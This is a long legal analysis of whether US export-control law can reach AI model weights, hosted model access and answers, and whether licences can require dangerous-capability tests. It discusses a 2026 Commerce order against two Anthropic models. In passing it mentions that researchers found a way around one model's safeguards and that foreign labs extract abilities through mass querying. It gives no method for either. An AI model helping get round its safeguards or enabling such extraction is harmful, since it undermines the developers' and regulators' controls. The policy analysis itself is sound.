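Suppose an Indian citizen on a temporary visa works for a developer in San Francisco and has permission to open the weight files. The permission alone is not an export. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal anything.

It is harder to decide whether a deemed export occurs when the engineer opens the file. BIS also wrote that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal the technology needed to make it, and someone who looks at a trillion numbers learns very little. But BIS considers releases only one type of transfer, so it kept the words "otherwise transferring" in the definition of a deemed export to cover other types. If the engineer receives a copy of the weights, the developer has probably made a deemed export to India, even if the engineer never looks at them.

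This conclusion holds only if the weights are technology or source code, because deemed exports don't include object code. Weights are more like object code because a machine produces them and people can't read them, although nobody compiles them from source code.

If BIS treated weights as software, it would have trouble calling them source code, so the Indian engineer could have a complete copy without a license as long as it stayed in the United States. BIS avoided this problem in January 2025 by classifying weights as technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein seems to agree, since he describes the weights as "the actual technology item itself" in an article quoted by the Harvard Law Review.

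Many developers keep their weights with a cloud company, which may employ foreign engineers. In 2011, BIS advised that a cloud company does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator sees technology that a customer has stored on the company's systems. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that BIS's cloud opinions put the burden of compliance on the customer instead. Burns (2011), an export lawyer, asked what this meant for customers whose controlled data such administrators could see. An AI developer that rents servers is one of these customers, so it may have to worry about the cloud company's staff as well as its own.

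### A prompt from Toronto

When a lawyer in Toronto asks a model hosted in Virginia to summarize a contract, the prompt and the answer cross the border, but the weights stay on the developer's server. The lawyer receives nothing that could run without that server. On an ordinary reading of the definition, the developer has sent a summary to Canada but not the model.

BIS reasoned similarly when companies began renting out computing power over the internet. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. If it sent them controlled software or manuals for using the service, those would still be exports.

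The 2009 opinion is an imperfect match for AI. In the service it considered, customers ran programs with their own data, and the provider could not see what they were running. An AI company supplies the model and can usually read the prompts. That access also matters because, under a restriction BIS said would still apply, an American may not knowingly provide a service that directly helps with certain missile programs or with chemical or biological weapons. A company that scans prompts for dangerous requests is more likely to know about such uses than one that only rents out processors.

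BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns a closer case, in which foreign customers used finished applications, with all their features, on an American server without downloading them. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" because the users sent in data and got processed data back. It applied this conclusion even to certain encryption software used by foreign governments that would ordinarily have raised licensing questions. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarized the cloud opinions, thought this one completed the explanation of how companies could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

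All three opinions were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page in August 2026, two months after the order to Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on them. BIS's 2016 rule also supports the opinions, because BIS explained in it that the EAR "do not control services as such", except for helping weapons programs and servicing items involved in a violation.

### How Commerce could answer

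Advisory opinions are a fairly weak basis for a whole industry to rely on. BIS warned in 2009 that any change in the facts it had been given could lead to a different result, and nobody had described anything like Fable to it. BIS can also change its position, although a court would expect it to explain why.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticizes the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, calling BIS's approach a "literalist view of software exports". It gives the example of a foreigner running Photoshop on an American server, who uses the program exactly as if it were on a computer at home, apart from a slight delay. If a control is meant to keep an ability from an adversary, it seems strange for the result to depend on where the file is.

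This objection is even stronger for AI, because a user in Beijing who wants to find flaws in a bank's software may get everything they need from the hosted model. But BIS regulates exports of items, and that user can use the model without receiving it, so the objection is more an argument for changing the rules than for reading them differently.

Commerce could point out that its definition of an export already includes some events in which nothing crosses a border. Under BIS's rules, handing control of certain spacecraft to a foreigner is an export, even if the spacecraft stays put. So is making controlled encryption software available online for transfer abroad without adequate precautions. But BIS covered these cases by writing them into its regulations, which it has not done for hosted models.

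A provision that BIS added in December 2024 might be more useful to Commerce. It puts software keys "that allow users the ability to use" a program under the same controls as the program, so a company that needs a license to send the program to a country also needs one to send the key. Commerce could argue that the login for a hosted model is such a key. But BIS also calls these "software license keys", which suggests codes that activate a copy the customer already has. If every login counted, the 2014 opinion would make little sense, since the foreign users of a cloud application presumably had to log in too.

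Commerce might also draw a comparison with the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But the Treasury relies on a different statute, which lets it regulate various kinds of "transactions". In the essay's view, Commerce probably can't simply borrow that approach to stretch the meaning of "release".

### The Remote Access Security Act

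The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill that Congress has been considering, would give BIS explicit power over this kind of use by adding "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item in another location. The item must be subject to US jurisdiction, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that using it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

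If weights are an item, this definition could cover both the lawyer in Toronto and a foreign student in Chicago who uses a model in Virginia, because it depends on whether the user is foreign and in a different place from the item, not on whether the access crosses a national border. Negligent access would also count, so a provider that made no effort to identify its users might be liable, although the bill would not lower the standard for criminal liability.

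The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In the debate, published in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Republican sponsor, Mike Lawler, said physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said current laws did not "explicitly cover" it. Supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but one of them, Michael Baumgartner, also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations. A hosted model that can find and exploit software flaws would arguably be such a tool.

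The bill has not become law. Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026. The committee also has a Senate version, introduced by two Republicans, including Dave McCormick, and two Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). In December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said that the Senate's annual defense bill included export-control measures from McCormick and others, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks did not name McCormick's measure, so it is unclear whether he meant the Senate version of this bill.

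Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed in June, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because members sometimes propose bills to remove doubt about an existing power, and Amo's word "explicitly" is consistent with that. Courts also tend to give little weight to an unpassed bill when they interpret an older statute, so one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

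BIS's own conduct is probably better evidence. According to the National Law Review article, BIS worried in 2023 that China could get around its chip controls by renting computing power, and wrote that it was still evaluating a "regulatory response". It therefore seems to have thought that its existing chip rules did not cover rentals, but that it might be able to write one that did. When it wrote such a rule in November 2026, it required licenses for supplying the chips and avoided calling the rental an export.

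### Copying a model through its answers

The best argument for treating access as an export is that it can let users copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In this process, called distillation, a foreign AI company might open thousands of accounts, ask a hosted model ten million questions, and train its own model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that this risk makes access equivalent to a release. It notes that Anthropic itself has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting abilities this way.

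The essay responds with an analogy to object code. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though this is difficult and inefficient, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that a conversation with a model likewise shouldn't count as a release of its weights just because distillation is possible.

The analogy works better for the student in Chicago than for a company in Beijing. Sending object code to Beijing is an export, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States. But the company in Beijing still doesn't receive the original weights. If each of its ten million replies is 1,000 tokens long, and a token takes up about four bytes, the replies come to:

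10,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 40,000,000,000 bytes, or 40 gigabytes

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2,000 gigabytes. A company that has collected a large amount of text from a hosted model does not have those weights, but it can use the text to make a different model with different weights. The company may acquire some valuable abilities this way, but the EAR control commodities, software and technology, and an ability is none of these.

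Commerce could reply that the collection of answers is technology. The statutory definition includes information needed to develop software or other technology, and training data seems to fit that better than a single answer does. Commerce would still have to show that the company needed these particular answers, when it might have used an open model or another provider. Even then, BIS would need a reason to require a license, and the control list no longer has an entry for the kind of model the company is trying to build.

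The argument is also too broad, because it would affect millions of foreigners who use hosted models without copying them. BIS's distinction between potential and actual access seems to fit these users well, and the argument does not justify requiring a license for ordinary uses such as summarizing a contract. It is much better suited to a rule against large-scale extraction, where the provider knows or should know what the customer is doing. Such a rule might require providers to look for suspicious accounts and cut them off.

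### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein has suggested a way to avoid the argument about releasing the model. As the Harvard Law Review essay describes it, a single answer from a model might itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop an item that the EAR control. If an engineer in Kazakhstan asks a model how to build a missile-grade gravimeter, and the model gives a correct and previously unpublished design, the provider has sent that design out of the United States, just as if an employee had emailed it.

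Rozenshtein's idea fits the existing definitions surprisingly well, because the model's answer plainly reaches the user and nobody has to decide whether the weights did. In its 2014 opinion, BIS found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". The bureau didn't explain what it meant, but the sentence is at least compatible with Rozenshtein's idea.

Most answers would not qualify as controlled technology. Recipes, contract summaries and ordinary debugging help are not technology for any controlled item, and an answer that only repeats published information is outside the EAR. The word "required" in BIS's definition of technology also limits the term to information peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance, so general advice about measuring gravity would not qualify.

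It is also unclear who would be responsible for the export. In a 2009 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer exports the results of its own computing, because the customer gets the main benefit. An AI company could claim the same protection, since its user asks for the design and receives it. But the company's claim seems weaker because its own model produces the design, while the cloud provider in the opinion did not know what its customers were doing. This is especially so if the company has seen the model give such answers before.

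The June order doesn't fit Rozenshtein's argument very well, since the order covered the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers might help someone make. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so a ban on access might again be a ban on potential technology. If answers are the problem, requiring a license for particular kinds of answers would be a more natural remedy than requiring one for every use of the model.

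### What BIS could require tests for

If BIS wants tests before a developer hosts a closed model abroad, it wouldn't have to defend a new theory of what an export is. Copying weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export on any ordinary reading, except possibly when the copy is encrypted, and BIS could close that gap. It would still need a license requirement and the power to attach tests to it. Testers could then examine the model before any copy left the country.

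A testing condition on hosted access would depend on Commerce's disputed reading from June. Developers could challenge the whole requirement by claiming that they had exported nothing, without disputing the tests themselves. According to Mayer Brown, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Some developers might prefer to cooperate, as OpenAI did, but BIS would then be relying more on their caution than on its regulations.

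Rozenshtein's argument would support a narrower test. If some of a model's answers are controlled technology, its developer has good reason to find out whether foreign users can get them despite its safeguards. Testers could ask the model for controlled missile or chemical weapons designs and have specialists check the results. If the model reliably refused, the developer would be less likely to make unlicensed exports, even if the weights contained dangerous knowledge. Officials would learn little from these tests about other risks, such as whether the model could carry out a cyberattack on its own.

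The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce much clearer authority to control hosted access if it became law. The Secretary would have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk. The Act doesn't mention evaluations, but a dangerous-capability evaluation would be an obvious source of evidence. Commerce might therefore need to test a model before it could control access to it, even if the developer had no duty to test it.

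## The legal routes to a license requirement and their limits

Since BIS deleted 4E091, no rule requires a license merely to copy weights to a server in Frankfurt. The bureau has four main ways to create a new requirement:

| Route | Who has to agree | How soon it can bind | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New list entry | BIS, after notice to Congress | On publication, though BIS allowed four months in 2025 | Until BIS removes it |
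| 0Y521 holding category | Commerce, Defense and State | On publication | One year, with up to two one-year extensions |
| Emerging-technology control | Several departments, after public comment | Probably months, unless an interim control can come first | Until BIS removes it |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce alone | Within hours | Until Commerce withdraws it |

### A new list entry

An entry like 4E091 has the firmest legal basis. Congress gave the President a general power in ECRA to control items, and listing them is the ordinary way to use it. BIS doesn't have to seek public comment first, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The President only has to notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the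 change. BIS could therefore adopt the January 2025 rule before collecting comments.

Describing the controlled models is the hard part, because exporters need to know which files require a license. The 10^26-operation threshold shows how quickly a limit based on training compute can stop reflecting how dangerous a model is. BIS could instead define controlled models by their dangerous capabilities, but a developer might then have to test its model to find out whether it was controlled, which might be an advantage for officials who want testing.

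Cremean observed in 2025 that the United States had been slow to list AI technologies and that its entries for AI software were narrow. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, a listing was unlikely because the administration had rescinded 4E091. But that obstacle is political, and BIS could remove it by changing its position.

### The temporary holding category

BIS created the 0Y521 series for items that should be controlled but match no existing entry, as it explained in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012). The Y stands for one of five letters. 0D521 is for software and 0E521 is for technology, according to Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*, so BIS would still have to decide whether model weights are software or technology.

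Commerce can add an item only if the Defense and State departments agree. In a later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said an item can be added because it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or because foreign policy reasons justify control. A model that can find unknown flaws in other countries' software would probably qualify on military or intelligence grounds.

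BIS lists these items in a table in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which was still in force in June 2026. BIS can identify an item by model number or by a broader description that may cover more than one company. It could therefore name a single AI model, as Commerce did in its letter to Anthropic, but the listing would be public. The lawyers McBride and Palmeri point out that exporters cannot use BIS's appeals process to contest a classification.

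The bureau has already used this category for AI. In 2020 it used 0D521 to control software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended* reports that BIS reviewed license applications case by case and offered only one license exception, for US government agencies.

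The main weakness is that a classification expires after a year. To extend it, the government must propose a control to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of countries that coordinate their export lists. For AI this would probably be the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes Russia. If the extensions run out before BIS writes a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

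This time limit would matter less for AI than for a machine tool, because BIS would probably need to rewrite its description of dangerous models every year anyway. Mayer Brown suggested the category as a next step after the June order, because a published entry would show all developers which technical thresholds concern the government.

### Emerging and foundational technologies

Congress wrote another route into ECRA for technologies too new to be on any list. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* (section 4817), officials must identify a technology before they control it. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments must run a regular process to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". They must consider how far foreign countries have developed each technology,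 how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

The Secretary of Commerce then controls the technologies this process identifies. At a minimum, exporters need a license to send them to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The Secretary of State must propose the same controls to the multilateral export control regimes. If a regime hasn't adopted a proposal after three years, US officials may reconsider whether to keep the control without other countries.

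Commerce began this work in November 2018, when it asked for public comments on how to identify emerging technologies. Ambrose (2018) reports that the notice covered 14 broad categories, including artificial intelligence and quantum information technology. But the notice did not itself identify any technology as emerging.

The Section 4817 process is slow, and officials might find it hard to justify a control on weights if Chinese open models are only a few months behind U.S. models. The section also covers "technology" rather than all items, so it may not cover weights if they are classified as software.

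The section also lets the Secretary exempt finished products that a company generally makes available to its customers. This exception is optional and would not have protected Fable, but it suggests that Congress was more concerned about companies sharing specialized knowledge than about products on general sale.

### Is-informed letters

The fastest route is a letter to one company. The letter to Anthropic relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). They let BIS require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia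 and Venezuela, plus two groups of countries that include Iran and North Korea.

A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. The definition of "military-intelligence end use" is also narrow, covering activities such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items to support one of these organizations.

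According to Just Security, BIS's letters to chip companies usually concern dealings with specific customers or other parties, and often come before broader public restrictions.

The weak point of a letter under section 744.22 is that BIS has to connect it to a particular kind of user in particular countries. The licensing rules reflect this by requiring an applicant to provide everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. A developer applying to serve a Danish hospital would have no such use or user to report, but its application would still face that presumption. This would work poorly for a license that developers are supposed to earn by passing tests.

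### The two grounds cited in June 2026

Commerce cited both section 744.22(b) and section 4817(b)(1) in its letter to Anthropic. BIS could use section 744.22 immediately, but only against a risk involving about ten countries. Section 4817 is not limited to those countries, but it applies only to technologies that officials have identified.

**Military intelligence.** The government's best argument is that any account could be used to divert a hosted model. A Chinese intelligence officer could sign up under a false name or through a company in Denmark, and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. If so, only a worldwide license requirement would remove the risk. "Specific exports" could mean exports of two specific models, and the rule covers Chinese military-intelligence users "wherever located". Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual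 basis for its concern.

But almost any popular product could reach a Chinese spy this way. If that were enough, BIS could use a rule about ten countries to require licenses for the whole world, and neither the list of countries nor the word "specific" would limit the agency much. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. In their June letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four members of Congress asked for the factual basis of this finding.

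A narrower letter would have been easier to defend. Commerce could have required a license for users in the named countries and for accounts whose owners Anthropic had not verified. Anthropic might still have had to suspend Fable while it checked identities, but it could have restored access for a verified customer in Copenhagen without applying for a license.

The wording of section 4817 is unusually helpful to the government because it lets the Secretary use interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly approved is-informed letters for these technologies. The government could add that an interim control would be nearly useless in an emergency if officials first had to spend months collecting comments.

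However, the same sentence covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires the interagency process and public comment. Interim controls still have a purpose on this reading, because Commerce could send letters after officials had identified a technology but before BIS had finished a regulation. ECRA's exemption from the APA doesn't remove the public comment requirement, because that requirement is in ECRA itself.

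Commerce might argue that the public had its chance to comment on AI in 2018, but this seems weak because the 2018 notice identified no emerging technology and the model was released eight years later. Officials may have identified frontier models as an emerging technology without announcing it, but then it is hard to see when the public could have commented. The State, Defense and Energy departments did not formally review the June order. They might have taken part in an earlier identification, but nobody has pointed to one.

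The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed this process, but they cited the wrong paragraph. The one they cited requires the Secretary to consider which countries face restrictions and who might use the technology. That requirement also poses a problem for Commerce, because its order did not distinguish between countries or users.

Writing before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thought a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were inadequate. Mayer Brown, which had seen the government's grounds, considered a worldwide requirement based on them unprecedented. The government seems to have had a reasonable case for some kind of letter, but a weak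 case for one this broad.

### What a court could review

ECRA's exemption also covers the parts of the APA on judicial review, so a company can't rely on them to challenge an export control. Companies normally use them to sue over a federal agency's decision, and can argue that the agency was "arbitrary and capricious", for example because it ignored evidence, gave no explanation or treated similar companies differently. These were the most obvious complaints about the June order.

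Proceedings over civil penalties are an exception. A developer could ignore an order, wait for BIS to fine it, and then defend itself at a formal hearing. Few companies would try this, since willful violations can also lead to criminal charges.

The remaining claims are that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the power Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution. FedEx made both claims in 2019, after BIS had penalized it over packages it carried for other people. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the company argued that the EAR exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and denied it due process. Commerce replied that the court had no jurisdiction over the *ultra vires* claim.

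FedEx lost, and lost again on appeal in 2022. The appeals court was willing to consider whether Commerce had exceeded its powers, but it required a plain violation of a limit set by Congress, not just a debatable reading of the statute. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said such claims are available mainly when an agency defies a specific prohibition in a statute. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law about another set of export rules, calls challenges in American courts "relative long shots".

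This standard affects the two grounds for the June order differently. The requirement to identify a technology first is in the statute, so a court could enforce it as a limit on Commerce's power, although the government would argue that skipping a procedure isn't the same as defying a prohibition. The country list in section 744.22 is in BIS's own regulation. Agencies are supposed to follow their regulations, but without the APA a company would find it harder to get a court to enforce them.

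A due process claim would focus on how the government acted. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and received no specific facts. Courts tend to accept brief notice in a real emergency, so the claim would be stronger if officials had refused to hear from the company afterward. However, they met with Anthropic's staff almost every day.

A company could also claim that officials were punishing it for its views. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge in California found the company's designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But a divided appeals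 court panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Commerce would be in a better position than the Pentagon, because Amazon's researchers had shown it a way around Fable's safeguards.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 to limit how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power plants. A challenger would argue that Commerce had newly found a power in a 2018 statute to decide who may use the most advanced AI models, while Congress was still debating a bill on remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)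 likewise describes the order as expanding controls from transfers of technology to the "mere usage" of models.

The government would answer that Congress deliberately drafted ECRA broadly, as Cremean also argues, and gave Commerce explicit power over technologies that didn't exist yet. It would also argue that judges should be slow to apply the major questions doctrine to national security, which the Supreme Court has not settled. In February 2026 the Court held that the President could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers statute, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

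The doctrine would probably threaten a general testing requirement more than it would threaten another letter. A rule that every frontier developer must pass government tests looks more like a new regulatory system, while an 18-day order against two models looks like an emergency measure. BIS could reduce the risk by limiting the rule to exports of unpublished weights, which are much closer to what it has always regulated.

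### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, is a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it filed the suit in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case.

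Because Anthropic was not a party to the suit, Legion had to show that the government had caused its loss. It argued that Anthropic had cut off access only under threat of penalties. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

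The APA claim was probably the weakest because of the exemption in ECRA. The ECRA claim was more promising, particularly the argument that using a hosted model isn't an export. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026), Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. This was correct but may not have helped much, because an is-informed letter doesn't require a list entry.

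No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge therefore never had to decide whether Lutnick's withdrawal of the order on June 30 had made the case moot by ending the dispute.

The withdrawal had already given Legion what it asked for, which would have been a strong argument for dismissal. Legion could have replied that Commerce could still reimpose the controls, and that courts don't normally let a defendant end a case by stopping conduct it is free to resume. But Legion would have needed to show a realistic chance of losing access again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

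Other challenges could end the same way, since a court may need more than 18 days just to rule on a preliminary injunction. The developer is best placed to sue, but it also has the most to lose from a long fight with the department that controls its exports. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in June, yet it chose to negotiate with Commerce. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, and Legion's experience supports the "least answerable" part.

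### Why emergency sanctions law is no easy substitute

IEEPA lets the President restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury uses it for most sanctions. One possible advantage of this alternative is that it isn't limited to exports, so the government would not have to prove that using a model is an export.

The Harvard Law Review essay describes this route as an even weaker legal basis than the EAR. One existing emergency order deals with foreign threats to American information technology, but it was designed for imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

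IEEPA also contains the Berman Amendment, which prevents the President from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials". Congress passed the amendment in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works from sanctions, and later extended it to any format or means of transmission. In 2020, federal judges relied on it in blocking restrictions on the video app TikTok.

Nobody knows whether an AI model qualifies for the exemption. Weights are information stored in a file, and Congress did not limit the exemption to things people can read. But a model is also a tool that people can use for acts very different from reading, such as breaking into a bank. The Treasury applies the exemption only to materials that already exist. This limit would favor someone selling a finished set of weights over a company selling access to a hosted model, which writes each answer on request.

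Congress put the amendment's limit into section 4817 as well, although the essay says the EAR lack it. Under that section, the Secretary "may not control" technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. This wording would have helped the argument about informational materials in Legion's complaint, because courts are most willing to hear an *ultra vires* claim when an agency defies a specific prohibition. Legion would still have had to persuade the judge that Fable or its answers were informational materials.

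### What Congress could enact

The Remote Access Security Act, if it became law, would settle the dispute about hosted access. It would not establish that weights are an item, and it would not cover weights a developer has published.

An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have gone further. It would have given Commerce express authority to control exports of AI systems that pose serious national security risks, including systems that make it much easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and systems that could carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. It would also have let Commerce restrict Americans from helping foreigners develop such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it never became law. Its sponsors, from both parties, wanted to protect future AI controls from legal challenges and to give BIS clearer authority over open models.

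A revived version could remove most of the doubts about the June order. Congress would need to state that model weights are items whether or not they count as technology, and decide whether BIS may control published weights and hosted access. It could also specify how the Berman Amendment applies. Any free-speech problem would remain, since Congress can't override the Constitution by statute.

Giving the government express power would not ensure that it used that power fairly. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process" for any licensing of frontier models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Congress could address these concerns by requiring Commerce to publish its tests, give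 developers its reasons and a short time to respond, and let emergency letters expire unless officials renew them. It could also restore ordinary judicial review of these orders, perhaps with a fast schedule and protection for classified evidence.

Congress could also require testing without using export law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. Developers would have to submit their models even if the weights never left the country and every user was American.

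## Whether a license can be made conditional on evaluations

If BIS has validly required a license to send a closed model's weights abroad, it could probably require tests for abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon as a condition of that license. Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power to attach conditions to licenses, and BIS already makes some chip exports depend on independent testing. BIS would find it harder to justify tests for ordinary product safety, and even a lawful condition could fail if BIS wrote it badly.

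### What the law says about conditions

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Secretary of Commerce require licenses "or other authorizations", including by "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons". It doesn't limit these conditions to particular kinds. The Secretary can also suspend or revoke licenses, demand information needed to carry out the Act, and take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit.

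BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the chapter of the EAR on licenses, makes the exporter responsible for meeting most license conditions and for telling the other parties in writing about any that apply to them. If an applicant concealed an important fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, so a developer that hid a bad test result would have been exporting without a license.

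BIS's usual license conditions are modest. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* gives examples, such as a ban on military use, that limit what people do with an item after it is exported. BIS stopped using these routinely in December 2014 because the regulations already covered them. The rules for satellite launches come closer to a testing requirement. Before BIS licenses a launch, the exporter must get the Defense Department to approve a plan for protecting the technology and the National Security Agency (NSA) to approve a separate plan for the encryption.

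The least risky step for BIS would be to ask developers for the results of tests they have already run, since it can demand information. To order new tests, it would have to rely on its power to impose conditions. Congress barred any fee for considering a license application, so CAISI probably couldn't charge a developer for a test that BIS needed to make its decision, though a private laboratory could.

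### Four places to put a test

| Where BIS puts the test | How it works | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one license | BIS grants the license but bars the export until the model passes | Exporting the model violates the license |
| Term of a license exception | Any developer whose model passes can export without applying | The developer has to apply for a license |
| Published review policy | BIS announces that it will treat applications more favorably if the model passes | BIS presumes denial |
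| Criterion for lifting an is-informed letter | BIS tells one company what result will end the license requirement | The requirement stays in force |

Attaching a condition to an individual license gives BIS the most control. Officials can fit the test to the model, and they keep control after granting the license because it normally lasts four years and BIS can revoke it without notice. A license exception suits developers that export often, but BIS would have to write one test that worked for every model. If BIS instead makes testing part of its license review policy, it can still refuse a license for a model that passes.

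A letter leaves officials with little power once the license requirement is lifted. Under BIS's rules, license conditions stop applying when the item no longer needs a license. If Commerce lifts a requirement because a model has passed a test, it also gives up its legal basis for demanding another test after the next update. Commerce was in this situation with Anthropic after June 30.

### Encryption reviews

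For years, BIS has reviewed encryption products before export. As BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* explains, exporters of certain products must file a technical questionnaire to use the license exception. The questionnaire goes to a reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The exporter may ship after 30 days if BIS hasn't objected, but BIS can pause that period by putting the request on hold. BIS can also ask for more information at any time, and an exporter that doesn't answer within 14 days may lose the exception for that product.

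The products that need this review include encryption software capable of "attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" computer networks, so BIS already sorts some software by the harm it could do. But the exporter only has to describe the software, and nobody has to test it. Relying on a description makes sense for a hacking tool, because its engineers built it to do particular things, but the developer of an AI model may not know whether the model can break into a network until someone tests it.

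For most of these products, exporters can start shipping to a list of mostly allied countries as soon as they file the request. If BIS used the same rule for AI, a developer could send weights to Germany before anyone had read its questionnaire.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also narrowed its review of encryption exports over time. In 2010 it dropped the 30-day wait for most mass-market encryption products and asked exporters to register and file an annual report instead. BIS may need to narrow AI testing requirements in a similar way as once-rare abilities become common.

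### Chip testing

The closest precedent is BIS's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which covers exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS previously presumed it would deny licenses for these exports. It now considers them case by case if the applicant makes a series of certifications, including that an independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

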